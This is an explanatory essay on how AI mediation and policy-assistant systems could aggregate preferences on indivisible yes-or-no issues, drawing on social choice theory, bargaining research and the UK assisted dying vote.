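# How AI systems that aggregate preferences should handle yes-or-no issues with no middle option

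## Yes-or-no issues and the AI systems that combine preferences

Preference aggregation means turning what many people want into one decision that applies to all of them. Voting and bargaining both do this. In recent years, researchers and governments have used AI systems for parts of this work. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it.

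Many disagreements have an obvious middle. If one party wants a tax of 10% and the other wants 20%, a mediator can propose 15%. An indivisible issue is harder to settle because it has two possible outcomes and no intermediate one that the parties recognise.

Assisted dying in England and Wales is a recent example. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill concerned adults whom doctors reasonably expect to die within six months. According to the UK government's summary, they could request, and lawfully receive, help to end their own lives. On 11 September 2026, the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the UK Parliament, rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026). The government stayed neutral, and members voted by conscience instead of by party. A year earlier, the same chamber had passed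 an almost identical bill by 23 votes. The September bill would have passed if nine of its opponents had switched sides, but its 270 supporters got none of the change they voted for.

An issue can be indivisible for three different reasons, and this bill shows all of them.

One reason assisted dying is treated as a yes-or-no issue is that a patient either receives help to die or does not. But this applies more to the single act than to the policy around it. A legislature can set the life-expectancy limit at three months or at twelve, and it can require approval from more doctors or fewer. Australia, Belgium and Spain all allow assisted dying, with different eligibility rules.

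Law can also rule out a middle option. The previous version of the assisted dying bill ran out of time in the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, where members had tabled more than 1,200 amendments. Supporters then looked to the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons override the Lords. The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* explains that the Commons must pass the same bill in two successive sessions to do this. The only exceptions are small technical updates and amendments that the Lords had already agreed. Members could suggest further amendments for the Lords to consider, but could not write them into the bill without losing the override. So supporters who wanted to keep the override available had to offer a fixed text, even if a softer one would have won over some doubters.

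The last reason is that the parties themselves refuse to divide the question. Archbishop Richard Moth, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales, called the bill "wrong in principle". Adding a third doctor or shortening the time limit would not meet that objection. Other opponents had complaints that better drafting might meet. The Royal College of Psychiatrists, for instance, saw too many unanswered questions about protecting people with mental illness. The 286 votes against therefore probably included both people who considered the issue indivisible and people who did not, and the count does not show how many were in each group.

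These differences affect what a mediator can usefully try. Negotiation cannot change physical facts. Whoever controls the procedure can sometimes relax a legal constraint, but only the parties can withdraw their own refusal.

### Four kinds of AI system

A mediator here is a person or AI system that proposes agreements but cannot impose them. A policy assistant is an AI system that advises public decision-makers or drafts text for them. Four kinds of existing system perform some of these tasks, and they differ in who makes the final decision.

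Some systems draft group statements. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model generates candidate statements (for example, 32) meant to express common ground, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winner. Members criticise that statement, and the system revises it. In experiments, participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators. Participants decide whether to approve a statement, and it binds no one. It may record agreement on one point and disagreement on another,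 in which case somebody still has to hold the vote.

Other systems help to mediate negotiations. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built one for the stage before the parties meet. It talks privately with one party about what they want and where they could give way, estimates their priorities, and writes a report for a human mediator, who then helps the parties reach their own agreement. Bergen and Kraus tested it on students preparing for an invented dispute between flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. In the first study, with 38 students, the AI and professional mediators raised trust and confidence by broadly similar amounts. The samples were small, and nobody tested the joint meeting that is supposed to follow. The system also cannot by itself find an exchange that depends on what the other side wants, because each conversation covers only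 one party.

A third group of systems learns one decision rule from many people's preferences and then applies it repeatedly. Researchers have studied such rules for matching kidney donors with patients and for distributing donated food. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each person has a list of weights for how much each feature of a case should count. The system combines the lists into one, uses it to score new cases and ranks them by score. People supply their weights at the start, and an organisation adopts the combined rule. The rule then produces each ranking without a new vote, so the organisation has in effect made a long series of decisions at once.

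Finally, some systems advise policymakers. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) lists four jobs for them: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting policy. A working example is Consult, a British government tool that sorts the public's written responses to a consultation into themes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated in its May 2025 record of the tool that Consult "makes no decisions" and that civil servants review its output. According to a UK government press release, officials checked the themes and read every response by hand when Consult was first used live, on a Scottish Government consultation.

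Even sorting responses can matter on a yes-or-no question. In DSIT's early test, which used the older model GPT-4o, Consult matched a senior adviser's judgment of whether a response was for or against a proposal about 85% of the time, and human labellers did about as well. That is accurate enough to map the arguments, but not to tell which side is ahead when opinion splits as closely as it did in the Commons. Officials and ministers still make the final decision, and Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed to.

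### Three blocs and two issues

A small example contains most of the difficulty. Three blocs of equal size, A, B and C, face two issues, X and Y. Each issue either passes or fails. Bloc A gains 5 if X passes and loses 1 if Y passes. Bloc B is the mirror image: it gains 5 if Y passes and loses 1 if X passes. Bloc C loses 1 from each. An issue that fails counts 0 for everyone. That leaves four possible outcomes:

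| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pass | 4 | 4 | -2 |
| Only X passes | 5 | -1 | -1 |
| Only Y passes | -1 | 5 | -1 |

The size of these numbers represents intensity, or how much a person gains or loses from the outcome of an issue, whichever side they take. A strongly supports X, while B and C mildly oppose it. An ordinary ballot records which side each person takes but not how intensely.

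Intensity of preference is hard to measure. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, let each voter divide a total weight of 1 among the issues. Bloc A would put 5/6 on X and 1/6 on Y, and C would put 1/2 on each. These weights show which issue a voter cares about more, but not that C has much less at stake overall than A. The payoffs in the table do show this, because they put all three blocs on a common scale. Tessler and colleagues question the assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's, and they point out that doing so gives people a reason to exaggerate. The example assumes that the payoffs are true and comparable.

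Preferences are separable when a person's side on one issue does not depend on how other issues are decided. All three blocs have separable preferences. For example, passing X is worth 5 to A whether Y fails (from 0 to 5) or passes (from -1 to 4). Real preferences are often not separable. A legislator might support assisted dying only if a separate bill to fund end-of-life care also passes, so asking for their view of the first bill alone makes little sense.

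Issue-by-issue majority is the set of outcomes that results from a separate majority vote on each issue. In the example, B and C vote down X, and A and C vote down Y, so everyone gets 0.

This method needs issues that are logically independent, as X and Y are. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example of issues that are not. Three experts judge whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level, whether exceeding it would leave the Arctic Ocean free of ice, and whether the ocean will be free of ice. Even if each expert is consistent, the majority answers can be yes to the first two claims and no to the third, which is a contradiction.

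A Condorcet winner is an outcome that a majority prefers to each alternative in a head-to-head vote. The three blocs do not have one:

- A and B prefer "both pass" to "neither passes", since each gets 4 instead of 0.
- A and C prefer "only X" to "both pass". A gets 5 instead of 4, and C loses 1 instead of 2.
- B and C prefer "neither passes" to "only X", since each avoids a loss of 1.

The majority preferences form a cycle. "Only Y" also loses, because A and C prefer "neither passes" to it. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer use a weaker definition, under which a Condorcet winner only has to avoid losing any head-to-head contest, but the example has no Condorcet winner under that definition either. Whichever outcome an AI system recommends, two of the three blocs prefer some specific alternative.

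A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. It would be the easiest kind of change for a mediator to propose, because nobody has a reason to object. No move between any two rows of the table is a Pareto improvement, because every move leaves at least one bloc worse off. For example, moving from "neither passes" to "both pass" gives A and B 4 more each but lowers C from 0 to -2.

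### Why averaging does not help

It is tempting to have a system average the blocs' positions, as it might with the tax rate. Write 1 for "pass" and 0 for "fail", and list X before Y. A's ideal outcome is then (1, 0), B's is (0, 1) and C's is (0, 0). The average is:

((1 + 0 + 0)/3, (0 + 1 + 0)/3) = (1/3, 1/3)

The only outcomes in the table are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one third of X and one third of Y is not available. More generally, Dietrich and List state that averaging works only where the set of possible values is closed under averaging, meaning that the average of any allowed values is also allowed. Weights in pounds meet this condition, but pass-or-fail results do not.

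Rounding the result does not help either. One third is closer to 0 than to 1, so rounding gives "neither passes", the same outcome as separate majority votes. The median, the middle value when all positions are put in order, also gives this outcome. For X the positions are 0, 0 and 1, so the median is 0. Both methods return an available outcome, but they leave out how much A and B care. One could also read 1/3 as a probability, or as a share of many similar decisions, but the parties would then be choosing a lottery or a long-run arrangement instead of settling X and Y now.

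Averaging people's decision rules avoids the problem of unavailable outcomes, since the average of two lists of weights is usually another usable list. But it can still fail to produce a compromise. Suppose 60% of people hold a list of weights *w* and the other 40% hold its opposite, -*w*. The average is 0.6*w* - 0.4*w* = 0.2*w*. Multiplying every score by 0.2 doesn't change the order of the cases, so the averaged rule always ranks them as the majority would. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove that the plain average can leave a minority with no influence.

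### Five views

There are five main views of what an AI mediator or policy assistant should do with issues like X and Y:

- It should look for a missed middle, an option between yes and no that the parties have overlooked and could accept.
- It should treat each issue separately and follow the majority on each.
- It should help the parties trade across issues, a practice called logrolling, so that each gives way where it cares less in return for support where it cares more.
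- It should share out wins over many decisions, so that a group forming a third of the people gets its way on about a third of them.
- It should keep certain issues out of any exchange, because they touch sacred values, which their holders refuse to exchange for money or other material gain.

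## First view: look for a middle option that the parties have missed

A mediator who takes this view suspects that the parties have described their dispute too narrowly. The argument for this view comes largely from research on war, where theorists have long asked why two sides would fight when a settlement would leave both better off.

### Why a settlement should exist

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives an example in which two countries dispute $100. Each can fight for it at a cost of $20, with a 50% chance of winning all of it. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side on average. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than a war, and there are many such splits.

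Now suppose that nobody can split the $100. Whoever steps aside gets nothing, which is worse than the $30 they expect from fighting, so neither side will do it. Fearon accepts that this could in principle cause a war. He mentions abortion as a possible parallel in domestic politics, though he isn't fully convinced.

Fearon answers that the parties can usually create something in between. If they toss a coin for the $100, each side expects $50, with no war costs to subtract. One side could also take the prize and pay the other $40. They could take turns, or bring in a second issue and trade. When disputants do none of these things, he thinks the obstacle is usually politics, such as what leaders can defend at home, rather than the issue itself. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two kings could have alternated every few years,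 but that would have broken so many conventions that probably nobody thought of proposing it.

### Issues that people refuse to divide

Ron Hassner, a political scientist who studies conflicts over religious sites, thinks that some things cannot be shared. In *holy places*, an online summary of his research, he argues that sacred sites are indivisible because of how believers experience them. Rival groups want to keep each other's rituals out of a place they consider holy, and neither group has any use for half a shrine. He describes more successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979, but he is pessimistic about sharing. He writes that coexistence "is only possible where it matters the least," and the exceptions he allows are small folk sites.

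Stacie Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006) argues that territory comes to look indivisible because of how politicians justify their claims to it during bargaining. They choose arguments that win supporters, and some of those arguments leave them unable to recognise any claim by the other side. She thinks this outcome was avoidable in Ulster, the case she studies. Her later book, *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, contrasts Northern Ireland with Jerusalem, since the two moved in opposite directions after 1998. The Good Friday Agreement of that year left sovereignty undivided, keeping Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wanted it, but it allowed a compromise on identity by recognising people's right to be British, Irish or both.

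People may find it very hard to give up a position even if they talked themselves into it. The anthropologist Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, quotes the political scientist Monica Toft, who argues that it makes no practical difference that people created such a position unless they can easily undo it. Sosis is more hopeful about land than about shrines. A temple has clear physical boundaries, but a believer's idea of a sacred land is abstract and may not match any map, so governments can sometimes divide the land without changing the idea. His example is Gaza, which Israeli governments had declared eternally united with Israel since 1972. Israel still transferred Gaza's government to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the settlers in 2005.

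The broadest data support both sides. Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, studied 191 territorial claims made between 1816 and 2001. Claims to land that people valued for intangible reasons, such as identity or sacred sites, led to more armed disputes and wars. Unexpectedly, states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over such land. The data cover only the Americas and Western Europe, so they leave out Jerusalem and Kashmir, two of the cases pessimists have most in mind.

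### Five ways to divide an issue

Division by degree keeps the act yes-or-no but adjusts the rule that governs it. A hospital cannot give half a kidney to each of two patients. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating kidneys used time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. Critics said this was unfair to older people and ignored urgency. Tessler and colleagues describe a 20-year process in which many rounds of public consultation led to a formula that weighs ten variables. Each kidney still goes to one person, but people could bargain over the weights.

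Abortion laws often work similarly, by setting a limit in weeks of pregnancy. This is a real middle option for people who disagree about timing. Someone who thinks every abortion is wrong may vote for an earlier limit as the lesser evil, but will not consider the question settled. Dividing a policy into degrees can also be a tactic for winning votes, which is more manipulation than compromise.

An issue can be divided by place, so that each area chooses its own rule. The Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition in the United States in 1933 and left alcohol largely to the states, many of which let counties or towns vote to stay dry. Local choice works when people mainly care about the rule they live under, but much less well when they object to a practice wherever it happens. In *Dobbs v. Jackson* (2022), the US Supreme Court returned abortion to the states, and campaigners on both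 sides have continued to seek national rules.

One way to divide an issue by time is to hold a trial period, which can work even for an act as hard to divide as an execution. Britain's Murder (Abolition of Death Penalty) Act 1965 abolished the death penalty for murder only until 31 July 1970, unless both Houses of Parliament voted to make the change permanent, which they did in December 1969. Members with doubts could support a five-year test without giving up the argument, and the death penalty would have returned if Parliament had done nothing. A trial period works less well when the act being tried is irreversible. Ending a trial of assisted dying could restore the earlier law, but it would not reverse the deaths that had taken place under the trial.

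Rivals for an office can also take turns, an option nobody suggested for the Spanish throne. After Israel's 1984 election, Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Shamir agreed to serve as prime minister for about two years each.

Division by chance means a lottery. In Fearon's example, Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Governments also use lotteries for school places and visas, but those lotteries distribute many similar prizes. A lottery over a single law decides the whole issue in one draw, so the mediator has to justify the odds.

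For disputes between two parties, Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a measure that can supply those odds. They score each outcome, for each party, by the share of all possible outcomes that the party ranks no higher. An outcome scores 0.8 for a party if 80% of the possibilities are no better for it. The fair compromise is the outcome *x* that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible:

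max over *x* of min{*s*₁(*x*), *s*₂(*x*)}

The scores use only each party's ranking, so the mediator does not have to measure how strongly anyone feels.

When a law either passes or fails, the parties can choose a probability *p* that it passes, and the possible outcomes are all the values of *p* from 0 to 1. A supporter prefers higher values and an opponent prefers lower ones, so the supporter gives *p* a score of *p* and the opponent gives it 1 − *p*. The lower of the two scores is highest at *p* = 1/2, so a fair coin flip is best by this measure, even if one side cares far more than the other.

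The multimatum is a procedure for reaching this compromise. One party offers a set of outcomes. The other either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose. Suppose the supporter offers only probabilities from 0.6 to 1, a range of width 0.4. The opponent can reply with the range from 0 to 0.4, leaving the supporter with at most 0.4. An opening offer of 0.5 to 1 would have secured 0.5. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly general conditions, two parties who know each other's preferences and plan ahead will end at the compromise. The mediator does not need to know their preferences.

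A lottery can even be better than an available middle option. Suppose each party values its favourite outcome at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a halfway option at less than 1/2. A coin toss between the two favourites is worth 1/2 to each party, so both prefer it to the halfway option. Under the measure, the halfway option has no chance of being chosen, but it still affects the odds of the other two. If one party values the halfway option at 0.4 and the other at 0.1, the first party's favourite gets about a 55% chance.

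So whoever lists the options has some control over the result. Echenique and Núñez also prove that any efficient outcome that gives neither party its favourite can be the "compromise" if the set of outcomes is measured in a suitable way. Their method handles only two parties, while most public questions involve many more.

The remaining way to create a middle option is for one side to compensate the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the two countries fought anyway.

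The three blocs A, B and C show why economists like compensation. If only X passes, A gains 5 and B and C lose 1 each. Suppose these numbers are money, and A pays 2 to each of the others. Each bloc then ends up with 1, compared with 0 when neither issue passes. A coin toss on X would not make everyone better off, because B and C would lose 0.5 each on average.

When the middle option is a payment, somebody still has to decide who deserves the money. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. On some moral questions, people also find the offer of money insulting.

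### How AI systems search for a middle

Most AI drafting tools look for a text that a group will endorse. The Habermas Machine is the natural starting point, although its language model, Chinchilla, is now very old. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 adults in the UK.

People usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to each other. They ranked the machine's statements before and after writing their critiques, then chose between the best original and the best revision. One question took about 15 minutes.

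*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that each of the machine's simulated elections included only 16 drafts, and that the real members then ranked four winners. The number of possible statements is practically unlimited, so a set of 16 can easily leave out a good one.

In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were trained and offered a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants chose the statement revised after the critiques over the original in 64% to 68% of cases. The machine also gave minorities at least their share of influence. Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

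Groups also became less divided. The gap between the share of members on the larger side of an issue and the share on the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of experiments, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, the gap did not change.

This result reflects people changing their minds, which is a good way to settle an issue but is different from finding an option between yes and no. The gap grows when people move to the same side of a yes-or-no question, and more of them moved towards the majority than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

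Later work comes closer to drafting compromises in the usual sense. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) had a model write a compromise between two opposing views and gave it feedback on how closely the text matched each view in empathy. Human raters strongly preferred the compromises written with this feedback.

In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), Briman, Shapiro and Talmon study larger groups that write a document together, such as a constitution. They represent each text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An AI mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a text between their positions, with more weight on the larger coalition. Members decide whether to move to the new text, and the process stops when one coalition has a majority. In simulations without human voters, the groups reached a majority-backed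 text that improved on the status quo. The method needs texts between the two positions, and a choice between only pass and fail offers none.

Formal logic gives a stricter version of this limit. In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki define a middle ground as a set of statements with substantial content. Each statement must follow from what at least one party believes and must not contradict any single statement by any party. They prove that a middle ground may not exist, and that there may be several incompatible ones.

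A bare yes-or-no issue has no middle ground under this definition. One party says that passing a bill is better than rejecting it, and the other says the reverse. Even the weaker claim that passing is "at least as good" contradicts the second party's view. A mediator has to add something to the question before there can be a middle option.

George and Ozaki's own example includes a middle option. One person would rather save one adult and four children from a car accident than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another person would choose the second group. Both could accept that saving the first group is at least as good as saving the second group without the dogs. This agreement does not settle which of the original groups to save, and George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision.

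### From a statement to a vote

The same gap appears in politics. Most of the British politicians who voted on assisted dying in September 2026, whichever side they took, could probably agree with the sentence "The law should respect the wishes of dying patients and protect vulnerable people from pressure," but the bill would still have failed.

The Habermas Machine experiments provide some evidence that people endorse statements in this way. After 60.3% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed. Yet after 66.6% of rounds, they said the group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. These figures add up to 126.9%, so in at least 26.9% of rounds, participants reported no change of view and still preferred the group's wording.

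Opinion on the policy did sometimes move. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from a 39% minority to a 51% majority. Agreement that the UK should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit, which were probably more entrenched, did not change. In an analysis they described as exploratory, the researchers found some evidence of a shift on five of the nine questions. They measured what people said just before and after the sessions, and nobody voted on an actual policy, so it is unknown how much of the support would survive a campaign or a binding vote.

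Other AI tools have improved discussions without changing people's positions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. These benefits are worth having, but because policy positions stayed the same, they would not change the result of a vote.

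Some critics think the search for consensus is itself a mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. A system that rewards agreement may steer people away from the point they disagree on.

Tessler and colleagues had a reply to this in 2024. People may endorse a group statement as a fair record of "settled disagreement" that can inform later proposals. This is a good defence of the statement, but on this account the decision still has to be made. In their 2026 article, they also accept that scaling up the method and optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little substance. Their small groups produced informative statements, but Tessler and colleagues do not assume that groups of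 thousands would do the same.

A mediator can easily check for hidden conflict. After the group approves a statement, the mediator can ask each member privately how they would now vote on the original question, and publish the results beside the statement. If the votes have not changed and the statement contains no new option, the mediator has not found a middle option. Another approach is to show the split openly. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements. Its software groups participants by how they voted and produces a map of their disagreement.

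Even a good compromise needs people willing to take part and to act on it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them what such a system could produce, so a good demonstration might change some minds. Tessler and colleagues warn that agreement in principle may not become workable policy unless the participants trust one another, and people who only write to a machine have little chance to build that trust.

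## Second view: decide every issue separately by majority

If nobody can find a middle option, one side has to lose. Supporters of the second view would decide which side loses by holding a separate majority vote on each issue. An AI system, such as a policy assistant, would only report which side has the majority on each issue and would not propose deals that link them.

### The case for keeping issues apart

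Anyone can trace each result to a majority on that issue. In the three-bloc example, separate votes reject both X and Y. If a mediator persuaded the group to pass both as a package instead, A and B would supply the majority, but two of the three blocs would still oppose each law.

The method also needs very little information. Each person answers yes or no, and nobody has to measure intensity.

People have no reason to lie about their answers, either. Casella and Macé (2020) point out in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* that a voter with separable preferences does best by voting honestly on each issue, because an honest vote either changes the result to the one the voter wants or changes nothing. The exception is a voter who has promised their vote to someone else. Such promises are hard to arrange in a referendum because, as Buchanan and Tullock explain in the chapter *Simple Majority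 Voting*, voters do not know when the next referendum will come, each is a tiny part of the electorate, and a secret ballot stops anyone from checking whether they kept their word. Nor does anyone gain by designing a package of issues, since people vote on each issue separately.

Parliamentary practice tends to favor separate votes. *On division of the question* (Kadane, 1972) quotes a rule from *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for meetings. Under this rule, any member can insist on dividing a motion that combines independent resolutions on different subjects.

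Dividing a proposal can help it pass. Kadane lists nine US states that put constitutional revisions to voters between 1967 and 1969. California, Maryland, New Mexico, New York and Rhode Island each offered a single package, and all five lost. Florida, Hawaii, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania divided their revisions into 37 questions in total, and 35 passed. Kadane's explanation is that most voters mildly favoured reform, but each change had a few fierce opponents, and a single package united them. Nine states are a small sample, and the table does not measure how strongly voters felt.

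### The only possible Condorcet winner

A mathematical result also supports separate votes. If preferences are separable and a Condorcet winner exists, that winner must be the issue-by-issue majority outcome. Casella and Macé trace this result to a 1967 article by Park, and Kadane proved it independently in 1972.

Suppose an outcome goes against the majority on at least one issue. Reversing the result on that issue alone gives a new outcome. Because preferences are separable, everyone in the majority on that issue prefers the new outcome, whatever the results on the other issues. The old outcome therefore loses a head-to-head vote and cannot be a Condorcet winner. This rules out every outcome except the one that follows the majority on every issue.

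The three blocs have no Condorcet winner, because the only outcome that could be one, "neither passes", loses to "both pass". Kadane shows that in such cases the issue-by-issue outcome always belongs to a cycle of outcomes that each beat every outcome outside the cycle. This does not help much here, because all four outcomes are in the cycle.

Limiting each amendment to one issue can break the cycle. If the group starts from "both pass", B and C vote to remove X, and then A and C vote to remove Y. No majority now supports adding X alone or Y alone, so the process stops at "neither passes". Kadane proves that, under this rule, some series of successful amendments leads from any starting point to the issue-by-issue outcome, which no further amendment can defeat. A and B could fairly complain that this outcome survives only because the rule stops them from proposing both changes at once.

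### Strong feelings and permanent losers

The most familiar objection is that a majority vote doesn't account for how strongly voters feel. Passing either X or Y alone would bring the three blocs a combined net gain of 3, but separate votes reject both.

Kadane gives an example in which deciding each issue separately by majority leaves everyone worse off. A committee of three voters considers three taxes. Each tax takes $1 from a different voter and gives 30 cents to each of the other two, so each passes by two votes to one. Once all three are in force, every voter has paid $1 and received 60 cents. Rejecting all three would be a Pareto improvement, leaving each voter 40 cents better off. Kadane suggests that the committee may do best to adjourn.

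Separate majority votes can also shut out a lasting minority. Suppose 60% of a population agree with each other on every question and the other 40% always disagree with them. After a hundred votes, the minority has won nothing. The Park and Kadane result does not protect the minority, because the majority's favourite outcome beats every alternative and is therefore a Condorcet winner. *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) examines how permanent winners and losers are related to majority cycles. Losers in a cycle have a chance to form a different majority later, but those facing a solid 60% bloc do not. This is one reason some people prefer rules that share out wins.

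### When most voters lose on most issues

Majorities can also do badly from majority votes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described how in 1976. Baharav and colleagues illustrate Anscombe's paradox with five voters and three issues:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Results the voter agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
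| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | |

Every issue passes, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three results. If the group then voted between passing everything and rejecting everything, and each voter chose the option that matched more of their views, rejecting everything would win 3–2.

This can happen because the wins are spread unevenly among the voters. Nine of the 15 individual answers in the table match the results, and six of those nine came from voters 4 and 5.

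In 1983, Carl Wagner found a simple condition that rules the paradox out: the winning sides must average at least three-quarters of the vote across all the issues. To see why, suppose more than half of the voters disagree with more than half of the results. Each of those voters agrees with less than half of the results. Even if everyone else agrees with every result, average agreement must be below

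½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

The average share of issues on which a voter agrees with the outcome equals the average size of the majority per issue, because both come from counting the same matches between votes and outcomes. The paradox therefore cannot occur when the average majority is three-quarters or more. In the table, the average is only 60%.

Wagner's condition guarantees that a group avoids the paradox, but a group with smaller majorities may avoid it too. In *Unanimity and the Anscombe's paradox*, Laffond and Lainé identify another safe case, in which no two voters disagree on too many issues. Neither condition is likely to hold for a set of bitterly contested questions. In September 2026, for example, about 51% of the votes cast in the House of Commons were against assisted dying.

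### Giving issues different weights

Counting the issues on which someone wins treats them all as equally important. Baharav and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways.

In the simpler version, everyone shares one set of weights. An official might decide, for example, that issue 1 counts twice as much as issue 2. With shared weights, any Condorcet winner must still follow the majority on each issue. Even when the issue-by-issue outcome lacks majority support, some other outcome always has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the issue-by-issue outcome on issues carrying more than half of the total weight.

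In the other version, each voter chooses their own weights, and the side with more total weight wins each issue. This can reverse the result of a headcount. Suppose bloc A puts 5/6 of its weight on X, B puts 1/6 and C puts 1/2. Support for X is 5/6 and opposition is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, so X passes. Y passes by the same arithmetic. The outcome changes from "neither passes" to "both pass", which is good for A and B but is the worst outcome for C.

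Personal weights can also make the paradox worse. Suppose two voters support issue 1 and each put 0.9 of their weight on it, while three voters oppose it and each put 0.55 on it. All five support issue 2. Issue 1 passes by 1.8 to 1.65, even though three of the five voters oppose it and consider it the more important issue. Those three will reject any outcome in which issue 1 passes. Baharav and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, every outcome with majority support can be almost as far as possible from the weighted results. The Park and Kadane result still applies to the headcount, but not to an outcome chosen by weight.

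The three-quarters rule still holds under both changes, as long as majorities are measured by weight. With shared weights, a stricter condition gives a stronger guarantee. If the winning side has at least three-quarters on every issue, the issue-by-issue outcome cannot lose to any alternative.

Without such a guarantee, an AI system could compare the issue-by-issue outcome with every alternative. This is easy for ten issues, which have 1,024 possible outcomes, but 30 issues have more than a billion. Baharav and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the list grows. They consider this an advantage because an opponent trying to overturn the result would also struggle to find the package that beats it. But if the list of public disputes is short, the opponent could find that package in seconds.

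### Voting for parties instead of issues

The five-voter table also illustrates the Ostrogorski paradox, which Rae and Daudt described in 1976. If a Red party supports all three proposals, a Black party opposes them all, and each voter chooses the party they agree with on more issues, Black wins 3–2 even though Red's position has majority support on each issue. Baharav and colleagues use the name more broadly, for any case in which the issue-by-issue outcome loses to some other package.

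Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, explains a harsher version that depends on how strongly voters care about each issue. Three groups, each with 20% of the voters, agree with Black on one issue each, and each group cares only about its own issue. Black wins 60% of the vote, even though 80% of voters side with Red on each issue.

These examples are more of a problem for voting on parties or packages than for voting on each issue separately. A supporter of separate votes can say the election went wrong because it forced voters to accept three answers at once. A critic can reply that voters who compared the whole packages preferred Black's. The table cannot settle this because it does not show how much each issue matters to each voter.

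The strict version of the paradox, in which the winning party is on the minority side of every issue, is probably rare. Gehrlein and Merlin, in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, calculate that its probability with three issues is below 2% in large electorates. With four issues it is close to zero, even under an assumption that exaggerates the risk. These figures come from mathematical models of voters, and real opinions may follow different patterns.

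Drutman looked for a similar effect in US survey data from before the 2024 presidential election, using four issues: abortion, healthcare, immigration and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Democratic position was more popular on each. About 27% of respondents agreed with the Democrats on all four, compared with 15% who agreed with the Republicans on all four. When Drutman combined the issues, Democrats held the majority in 54% of the bundles, which is a smaller lead than the separate issues would suggest but not a full reversal.

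The race was close partly because of how people weighed the issues. Joe Biden led 54% to 21% among those who agreed with the Democrats on three of the four issues, while Donald Trump led 70% to 4% among those who agreed with the Republicans on three. Drutman concludes that voters put more weight on the issues where they sided with Republicans. Four different issues might have given a different result.

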